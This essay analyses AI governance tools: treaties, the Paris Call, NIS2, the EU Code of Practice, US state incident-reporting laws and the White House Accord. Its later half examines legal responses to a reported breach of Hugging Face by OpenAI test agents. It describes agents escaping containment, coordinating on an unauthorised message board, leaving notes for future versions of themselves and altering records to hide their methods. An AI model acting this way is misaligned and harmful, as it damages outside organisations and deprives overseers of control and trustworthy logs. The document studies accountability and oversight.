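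Nuclear safeguards also took decades to build and still failed in places. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not discover Iraq's secret nuclear programme until after the 1991 war, which led the agency to seek wider rights of access. North Korea expelled inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council but can't punish it, and the United States and China can each veto action there. An AI treaty would need both countries as members, and the council would probably do little to enforce it against either.

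The comparison with arms control supports a narrower plan than its advocates often want. Inspections could probably detect a very large new training run, at least for some years, if governments started tracking chips before too many had unknown owners. They would do much less about existing models. Delaying large new runs could still be valuable if safety researchers used the time well.

### The Paris Call

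States and companies can also make promises without accepting any of this. On 9 November 2026, the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration on advanced AI. Government.nl's copy, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says frontier models "transcend national borders" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

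*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised mechanisms to shut systems down, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks enforcement power.

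The Call sets no common limit on risk and no deadline. If a signatory decides that outside testing isn't appropriate for its next model, nobody can show that it has broken its commitment. By contrast, a 2 × 10^26 training run would breach a 10^26 cap, whatever the developer thinks of its own safety. The White House Accord, which American AI companies signed in September, is voluntary too.

The Call does have an advantage over a treaty, because companies signed it themselves and can start at once. Incident alerts would be useful even without inspectors, since governments now often learn of a failure from the press. A signatory that advertised a shutdown mechanism it didn't have could face a deception suit in the United States, but the phrase "where appropriate" is too vague to support much of a claim.

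### People outside the agreement

Arms control seldom offers a remedy to the people it fails to protect. If an autonomous drone kills a farmer by mistake, the family can't bring a claim under the weapons convention, because states owe its duties to each other. The farmer's government might demand reparation from the state that used the drone, but it may be too weak or unwilling to insist. A cap on training would likewise not help a company whose records an AI agent had destroyed, because the inspectors' job would end once they had reported the breach.

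Those affected by these decisions also get few public reasons for them. The delegates in Geneva settled the final wording on autonomous weapons in a closed meeting. The American rule on data centres took effect the day it was published, with public comments due two months later, by 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. American law keeps licence applications confidential and exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

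Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation of a refusal could reveal to a smuggler what officials know. The Dutch state made the same argument about SyRI, but it had to justify itself to a court. A Malaysian data centre that loses its main customer under the new rule has no comparable right to make the US government explain itself.

A limit on computing power also does not prevent harms that need little of it. A tool that ranks job applicants unfairly can run on a single chip, so inspectors looking for sites with 30,000 chips would have no reason to inspect the place where it runs.

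## Critical infrastructure regulation and duties on operators

An AI tool that runs on a single chip is too small for arms inspectors to look for, but it could black out a city from the control room of an electricity company. Under critical infrastructure regulation, the state identifies operators whose failure would harm many other people, requires them to keep their systems secure at all times, and checks on them even if nothing has gone wrong.

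### How NIS2 supervises an operator

The EU's main law of this kind is NIS2, short for the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), which each member state carries out through its own legislation. Suppose a company distributes electricity to 400,000 homes and has a yearly turnover of €2 billion. NIS2 applies to it as follows:

1. Designation. NIS2 covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, banking and drinking water. Most medium-sized and large companies in those sectors come under it automatically. A government can add a small one, for instance if nobody else in the country provides the same essential service.
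2. Continuous duties. The company must analyse its risks, keep backups, control who has access, train its staff and check the security of its suppliers. Its directors must approve these measures and can be liable if they neglect them.
3. Incident reports. The company sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.
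4. Supervision. The national authority can inspect the premises, scan the company's systems and require an audit by an independent body. Because this is a large energy company, the authority can do so without any sign of a breach.
5. Sanctions. The authority can give binding orders. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is €40 million here. In serious cases, the chief executive can temporarily lose the right to manage the company.

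The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Finding that the company never changed the default passwords at its substations can be enough for an order or a fine. A summary by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also counts near misses as reportable if they could have caused severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others. The standard is the weak point, because NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and a company and its regulator can disagree about how much security is enough, as they can over the AI Act's essential requirements.

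### AI inside infrastructure

The phrase "AI and critical infrastructure" can refer to the AI that a power company, waterworks or bank uses in its operations and is responsible for. It can also refer to a proposal to treat AI developers as critical operators and supervise them like power companies.

The EU's AI Act mainly addresses AI inside infrastructure. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main is an example. Software that only helps a waterworks buy cheaper electricity is probably outside this category, even if the waterworks depends on it every day. So are components used only for cybersecurity. The high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027, but NIS2 already requires the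 waterworks to secure its systems, including any AI in them.

The AI Act's infrastructure category does not include banks, but a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, makes them manage the risks of the technology they buy. New York's financial regulator took a similar approach in May 2026. Faegre Drinker reports that it warned the companies it supervises about models that can find and exploit security flaws unusually fast, and gave them guidance on protecting their systems. Neither approach requires the regulator to have power over the AI developer. However, a bank can usually check its supplier only as far as their contract allows, and a small bank has little chance of getting OpenAI to change its standard terms.

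In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for dividing responsibility for AI safety in critical infrastructure. Cloud companies would secure the computers, AI developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and infrastructure operators would monitor the AI they used. Public bodies and civil society also had roles. An advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the framework.

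The framework soon lost its political support. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the board, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees. The framework was never legally binding, so operators can still follow it but don't have to. An executive order of 2 June 2026 focuses instead on fixing software. Faegre Drinker describes a clearinghouse through which officials and companies are to find and repair vulnerabilities. That should help a water utility with old software, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if the utility's AI fails.

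### The developer as a critical operator

Treating a developer as critical infrastructure makes most sense if many other organisations depend on it. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. It said this was the only way to comply with a federal export-control directive to cut off foreign nationals. A hospital that had built its appointment system on Fable 5 would have needed a substitute that day. NIS2's duties on backups and continuity are meant for such situations, although they are of little use if the government itself orders the shutdown.

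The case for infrastructure regulation is less straightforward if the worry is that a model will endanger people who don't use it. Security duties would help keep criminals from stealing the model. But a model can help someone plan an attack while the developer's service runs normally, so a regulator who measures interruptions would find nothing wrong. Supervisors of AI developers would therefore have to examine what the models can do, which electricity regulators have not had to do.

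No government appears to have formally designated a company as a critical operator because it develops AI models. It is hard to be certain, since the United States and China both keep some lists of critical operators secret. Several measures come close:

- Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU financial supervisors can designate technology companies on which banks depend. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, but they were on the list as cloud suppliers.
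- Britain declared data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. That covers the buildings where models run, but not the companies that train them.
- Trump's June order set up a classified process for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access before release, but don't have to.

Governments have usually imposed duties on developers through AI laws rather than by designating them as critical infrastructure operators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that legislators in the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Japan have addressed systemic risk assessment in some depth, and that the duty there falls mainly on the company that provides the model. Elsewhere, laws and policies recognise the task but do not require it. Across all 20 jurisdictions,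 46 percent of the provisions on risk assessment give the work to a public authority.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to supervising developers under rules like those in NIS2. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms, but it sets no deadline in days. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

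The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on the harm. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company has two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy group, reports a 15-day limit for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for violations of fundamental rights. The duty to report applies even if the company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

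The report has to describe the chain of events, the model's part in them, the harm and the root cause. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories must also look for incidents in the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. Otherwise, a developer may not learn what its model did on someone else's computers.

The Code also makes companies decide in advance who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Suppose a team wants to release a model that has become better at hacking. The executive in charge of the model owns the risk and must reduce it. A risk officer's staff monitor the work and challenge the executive's judgment. Auditors check whether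 the safeguards function, and a committee of the board oversees everyone. Banks organise their risk management in much the same way.

People in these roles must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is important at a company where safety researchers compete with product teams for chips. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October accuse it of breaking a promise about safety researchers' access to computing power.

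Signing the Code has limited legal effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* notes that a company can use the Code to help show that it complies with the Act, but only harmonised standards create a formal presumption of compliance. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for everyone. Meta refused to sign in 2025, complaining that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta must still report serious incidents, but it has more room to dispute when it must do so.

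### An incident on a Monday morning

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer's control, breaks into the electricity company described above, and destroys several transformers. Two engineers are injured. The developer is based in San Francisco, also offers the model in New York and the EU, and has signed the Code. At 09:00 European time on Monday 11 January 2027, both companies discover what happened, and nobody is in further danger.

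| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Electricity company, to the national authority or its cyber response team | Learning of a significant incident | Tuesday 12 January, 09:00 | Notification by Thursday 14 January, 09:00; final report a month after the notification |
| EU Code | Developer, to the AI Office | Learning that its model was, or may have been, the cause | Wednesday 13 January | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of that |
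| New York's RAISE Act | Developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Establishing, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred | Thursday 14 January, 09:00 | At the office's discretion |
| California's SB 53 | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovering the incident | Tuesday 26 January | No fixed date |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the same incident a month earlier would have had no deadline in New York. If lives were still at risk on the Monday, California and New York would both require a warning to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours, by 09:00 on Tuesday. The 24-hour limit appears in the California Legislature's text of SB 53 and in PolicyRisk's summary of the New York act.

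Small changes in the facts alter the result. If the agent had only tripped switches that engineers could reset, the disruption would hardly be irreversible, so the Code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach would apply and the developer would have until Saturday 16 January. If nobody had been injured, the state laws might not require a report. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a few other cases, and New York's amended law largely follows it. For this purpose, California sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The electricity company would still have to report under NIS2, because that duty depends on the disruption.

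The trigger can matter as much as the number of days. Suppose the developer strongly suspects its agent on Monday but doesn't confirm it until Friday. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York lawmakers insisted on covering reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred. New York's deadline would still be Thursday, but California's could move to 30 January.

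The electricity company must report first, although it probably knows least about why the agent attacked. The authority must respond, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and can advise on limiting the damage. But the best evidence is in the developer's logs, and the developer's reports all go to officials. Unless those officials or the developer share what they know with the company, engineers may reconnect the network without knowing whether the agent could get back in.

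### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the United States relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during tests.

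Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises four layers of protection: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. These layers closely resemble the four roles in the EU Code, which Meta turned down before accepting this accord in Washington.

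The Accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors will therefore start before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing.

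An audit under the Accord also differs from one under NIS2 in ways that the word "audit" hides:

| Question | NIS2 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an audit is needed? | The authority can demand one at any time | The company has agreed to have one |
| Who gets the results? | The authority, for the audits it orders | The company's board committee |
| Who sets the standard? | Legislators and national authorities | Each company, with regular meetings among them |
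| What happens if the company refuses? | Orders, fines and possibly a ban on its managers | No legal penalty |

Under both NIS2 and the Accord, the audited company normally pays for the audit. The two differ more in who sees an auditor's bad findings, which reach a regulator under NIS2 but can stay inside the company under the Accord. A board committee that takes its work seriously could still delay a release, but it answers to shareholders who may lose money from the delay.

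The federal task force that oversees the Accord has threatened AI companies without saying what it would do to them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned in October that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. They plan an early-warning system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and it did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. The June directive to Anthropic shows that the government can act forcefully, but emergency orders are a poor substitute for annual inspections.

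The Accord's advantage is speed, since the companies' first deadlines come three months after they signed, whereas NIS2 gave member states almost two years to pass their laws. As with the Paris Call, a company that advertised safeguards it didn't have could face a deception suit. The companies accept in the Accord that it may make sense to turn the measures into law. The Illinois legislature went further in the spring by passing a bill that requires independent audits of frontier developers, and in June Governor JB Pritzker planned to sign it.

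### Secrecy, missing reports and costs

The public sees little of this supervision. California lets large developers submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and only officials with a specific need to know may see reports on such use. This gives the state information that the EU may never receive about a model used only inside the company that developed it. The public gets only yearly reports, which California's emergency office must send to the legislature from January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's yearly reports will start in 2028, with names removed. Under NIS2, national authorities send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months.

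Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Keeping the rules themselves secret is harder to justify, because outsiders can't judge whether a review is strict if they don't know what it examines. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models under his June order.

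Regulators also depend on operators to report their own failures. Suppose a developer expects that reporting an incident would alert its customers and lose it $30 million in contracts. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so hiding the incident would cost $31 million if it came out and nothing if it didn't. Hiding it is then cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 97 percent. Confidential reporting weakens this incentive, since a company loses less if its customers don't find out. New York also lets members of the public report incidents, and Connecticut and California protect whistleblowers. Even an honest company can't report an incident it has missed. NIS2's inspections and scans partly solve this problem for a power company, but neither SB 53 nor New York's law provides for regular inspections of AI developers.

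Another objection is that such duties protect established companies. If compliance costs $4 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $40 million. California and New York therefore reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The exemption helps competition, but a small company with a dangerous model gets less scrutiny. With the Accord, the concern is instead that its signatories will meet to write standards that could later bind their rivals.

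Large developers may also gain public money. In a letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked for more government investment in protecting hospitals and water systems. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* responds that if the threat justifies government action, it also justifies binding rules on the companies creating it. Hospitals with outdated software need the money regardless of who is to blame. But if taxpayers pay for the defences while developers face only voluntary duties, the developers have less reason to make their models safer.

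The two injured engineers would receive nothing under any of these rules. Fines under NIS2 go to the state, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that New York's act gives individuals no right to sue. The engineers would have to bring a product liability or negligence claim. The developer's incident report could be valuable evidence, but they might have to ask a court to order its disclosure.

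## One incident under several laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for more than 18 million developers. Neither the United States nor the EU had a law specifically about agents that escape from a test, so officials and litigants used the powers they already had. One nonprofit sued, while state attorneys general, the FTC, two senators and the EU's AI Office demanded evidence, each for a different reason.

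### What OpenAI knew and when

In a July statement quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives figures from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

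The legal responses depend less on how the agents got in than on what OpenAI did beforehand. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together a timeline, mostly from the company's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but does not shut anything down |
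| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert shows that someone or something has taken control of an internal tool; OpenAI adds partial protections and resumes the work |
| 10–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its own models were involved |
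| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models and stops training, then finds one last copy still running |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

METR and Redwood did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the company responded, so the independent evidence is thinnest on the points that matter most in law. Unless someone can compel OpenAI to hand over more evidence, a court or regulator would have to rely largely on the company's own account. This is why most of the responses so far have been demands for records.

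### The LASST suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. California's computer-access law forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. The owner of the computers can sue for damages under that law, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law. That law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets LASST base its claim on a violation of the computer-access law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to leave outsiders to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. To establish standing, LASST says it had to divert work and resources to the incident.

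Unauthorised access should be easy to prove, since OpenAI has admitted its models were responsible. Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly will be harder. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". American courts usually find wilful blindness when someone believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff knew about the internal takeover and restarted the work anyway. That is good evidence that they ignored a danger, but weaker evidence that they expected the agents to attack another company or avoided finding out whether the agents would.

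The complaint also alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly. If a court attributed the software's knowledge to the company, LASST would not have to prove what any employee knew. Courts already attribute employees' knowledge to their employers, but extending that rule to software would be a major change.

Assembly Bill 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, may help LASST less than it seems. It removes that defence but doesn't establish what OpenAI knew. As worded in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law also refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". The agents attacked Hugging Face, so LASST would have to persuade the court that its own diverted resources count as harm.

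LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. The first part mostly repeats existing law, although OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed. The second part doesn't specify what OpenAI would have to change. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that the aim is to change how companies develop AI. An order to keep hacking tests physically separate from the internet, for example, would serve that aim better and be easier for a judge to enforce.

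OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face would have a simpler case, because it owns the computers and could claim its own losses. However, TechSpot reports that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so it may not want to sue a major customer.

### Letters and subpoenas from the states

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, telling it to preserve every record of the breach, including any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Such a letter doesn't have to allege a particular wrong. It puts the company on notice that a lawsuit is likely, and a company that then destroys relevant records risks penalties in court. For instance, a judge may tell the jury to assume that the missing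 records were damaging. The letter matters for agents' notes because a routine clean-up of test data could easily delete them.

A subpoena orders a company to hand over records. California's attorney general has served one on OpenAI in an ongoing investigation. An attorney general can generally issue a subpoena before deciding whether to sue, so the state needs only a legitimate reason to investigate.

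Alabama and Montana also opened investigations, and both described the incident as a data breach. That label doesn't fit OpenAI well, because state data breach laws mainly require a company that holds personal data to protect it and to tell people when someone steals it. In this incident, Hugging Face held the data and OpenAI's agents were the intruders. A state that wanted to hold OpenAI responsible would probably have a better case under its trade practices act or its law against computer intrusion.

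Nguyen and colleagues still counted the California, Alabama and Montana inquiries as active in early November. Florida has already cited the breach in its request to halt new models. The earlier demands may also help states that have sued mainly over advertising, because internal records could show what OpenAI knew when it called its products safe.

### The FTC inquiry

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC began its investigation earlier in the year. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can use before filing a case. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also plans to make top executives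 testify. These details come from one unnamed person, although the FTC had already confirmed the investigation, as *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out.

A company's incident records could support a deception case if they contradict its marketing. Suppose a company told business customers in June that it always tests its models in sealed environments, but its staff had recorded an agent on the internet in May. The FTC could compare the June statement with the May incident record and would not have to explain why the agent behaved as it did.

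An unfairness case would concern the break-in itself. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided it, and under the unfairness test the victims need not be OpenAI's customers. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and OpenAI could argue that hacking tests make later products safer and that this benefit outweighs the injury. The FTC could answer that careful testing could bring the same benefit.

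If the agency found a violation, it would probably seek an order about future conduct. In its data security cases, such orders often require a security programme and regular outside assessments for 20 years. Disobeying the order could bring fines. The demands of 14 October, the latest reported step, are not an accusation.

The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the federal task force that oversees the White House Accord. He can therefore press companies for voluntary promises in one role and investigate them in the other. This could make enforcement better informed, but it could also tempt the government to accept a weak settlement in exchange for new promises.

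### The Senate inquiry

Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already sent a letter with a 24 September deadline. TechSpot reports that Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures, restrictions on the independent investigators, and whether changes to OpenAI's Astra model made its behaviour harder to monitor.

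The Senate can investigate any subject on which Congress might legislate, without alleging or proving that OpenAI broke a law. OpenAI doesn't have to answer a senator's letter, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and knowingly giving false information to a congressional investigation can be a crime. The Senate's main power is to help change the law, as Hawley and Murphy have tried to do with their liability bill. It can't award damages or order OpenAI to change its tests.

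The answers to Blumenthal's questions could also fill some of the gaps in METR and Redwood's investigation, and a senator can publish information that a prosecutor or regulator would normally keep confidential.

### From information requests to formal proceedings

The EU inquiry covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The European response has moved through the first two of four stages:

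1. Voluntary contact. Foo (2026) reports that both companies briefed the European Commission before they went public.
2. Information requests. The AI Office judged the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more. Henna Virkkunen had said earlier that answering such requests would become mandatory in August, Agence Europe reports. A company that refuses, or gives misleading answers, can face a fine for that alone. But a request is not a finding that the company broke the law.
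3. Formal proceedings. The Commission would announce that it suspects a breach and is investigating it. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to do this and might start that month or in January.
4. A decision. The Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it.

The distinction matters because headlines since October have often said the EU is "investigating" both companies. The Commission's spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

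The requests also go beyond the two incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Virkkunen telling the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They cover external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

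The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people in the summer, and Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38.

### Does the AI Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

Lawyers object that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. The Act's definition supports him, because putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, or for the provider's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not supply the agents to Hugging Face, and breaking into it was not their intended purpose.

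An unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But in the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to intervene, but not why the AI Act allows it to. The exemption depends on when an activity takes place and doesn't mention where its effects are felt. Laboratories that handle viruses also have to follow containment rules before anything escapes. If the Act applies only after an escape, the Commission can punish a failure but can't inspect the AI laboratory beforehand.

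People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a better argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks, expressly including those that stem from a model's development. On this theory, the violation would be an inadequate assessment or inadequate safeguards, and the break-in would be evidence of it. The Commission would not have to show that anyone put the escaped agents into service.

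This argument has three weak points. The first is that it depends on which model was involved. Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, and OpenAI says that an unreleased research prototype was mainly responsible. If the duty applies separately to each model, the prototype may not have been subject to any duties yet. However, OpenAI described only the prototype as "prerelease", which suggests that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. The exemption for testing before release would then be hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the version with weaker refusals counts as a different model.

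Second, the Commission would have to connect the failure to a systemic risk, which the Act defines by its significant impact on the EU market. An attack on one hosting company may not have a large enough impact by itself. The Commission could point out that hundreds of thousands of companies use Hugging Face, and that a similar escape could reach a hospital or an electricity network.

The third is timing. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, after the breach, so OpenAI could contest a fine for what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the risk assessment or safeguards were still inadequate in August or later, which may explain why it has asked about current practices.

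The choice between these arguments also affects other developers. If an agent's escape brings a test under the Act, a company that has never sold a model in Europe could be covered once one of its agents causes damage there. If the duty comes from having a model already on the market, established providers would have to plan for dangerous tests in advance, but a new laboratory with no European product would not. The second argument, based on risk assessment, has more support in the Act's text, but it would leave out some developers whose tests might be dangerous.

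### Who benefits from calling the agents rogue?

Nguyen and colleagues object to how officials and companies talk about the breach. They argue that a model has no intent of its own and that its outputs result from people's decisions about goals, access and safeguards. Investigators who ask why the agents "went rogue" treat the event as strange and unforeseeable, which is what a company facing a negligence claim wants. Nguyen and colleagues therefore say investigators should begin with the managers' decisions.

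The timeline supports Nguyen and colleagues. OpenAI weakened the models' refusals on purpose, then received three warnings before the attack and restarted the work after the third. They add that OpenAI's own researchers told a security conference that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents deliberately, so the company can hardly call the idea unimaginable. They propose the term "AI model hazards" for what they see as conventional failures of safeguards. They also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Those researchers could be important witnesses.

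However, the "rogue" label doesn't help the company everywhere. In a deception case, the agents' motives are irrelevant. In California, Assembly Bill 316 rules out the simplest version of the defence, that the AI acted autonomously. In Brussels, the label hurts OpenAI because the Commission official's argument depends on the agents having escaped. If OpenAI accepted that its managers had controlled everything, it would look more responsible for the incident in San Francisco, but it could argue in Brussels that this was an ordinary test and therefore exempt.

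There is also a good case for treating the models' behaviour as a separate hazard. A gas leaks through a crack by chance, but agents search for the crack and can tell one another where it is. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts to get out, and 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70 percent

A manager who judged the safeguard by how well it held back a single agent would greatly overestimate how well it would hold back the group. Once one agent got out, it could also tell the others how, so later attempts would succeed more often.

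An agent's behaviour can also make the evidence less reliable. METR and Redwood found that the agents experimented with altering their records to hide how they had completed tasks. An investigator who trusts the logs, as they might when examining a faulty boiler, could reach the wrong conclusion about what happened.

A third reason comes from the EU's Scientific Panel, which told Virkkunen that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. If that is right, an inquiry that only corrects OpenAI's alert procedures could leave the company unprepared for its next model. Two companies also had similar incidents in the same summer, which suggests a shared technical problem, although both may simply have tested too hastily.

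None of this excuses a company. The keeper of a dog known to bite can't avoid liability by saying that the dog made the decision, but the dog's temperament determines what sort of fence the keeper needs. Similarly, investigators need to understand the agents' behaviour to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and they need the managers' records to judge whether OpenAI was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues are right that starting with the agents' behaviour and never reaching the question of OpenAI's fault would help the company.

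### The responses compared

| Response | Wrong alleged or suspected | Trigger | What the enforcer must prove | What it could lead to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST suit | Unlawful and unfair business practices | Unauthorised access, plus a loss to LASST | That OpenAI knowingly caused the access, or acted unfairly | Injunction | Filed 29 September; OpenAI disputes it |
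| State attorneys general | Possible breaches of state law | Grounds to investigate | Nothing yet; the elements of the state law if they sue | Records now, penalties and injunctions after a suit | California, Alabama and Montana inquiries active in November |
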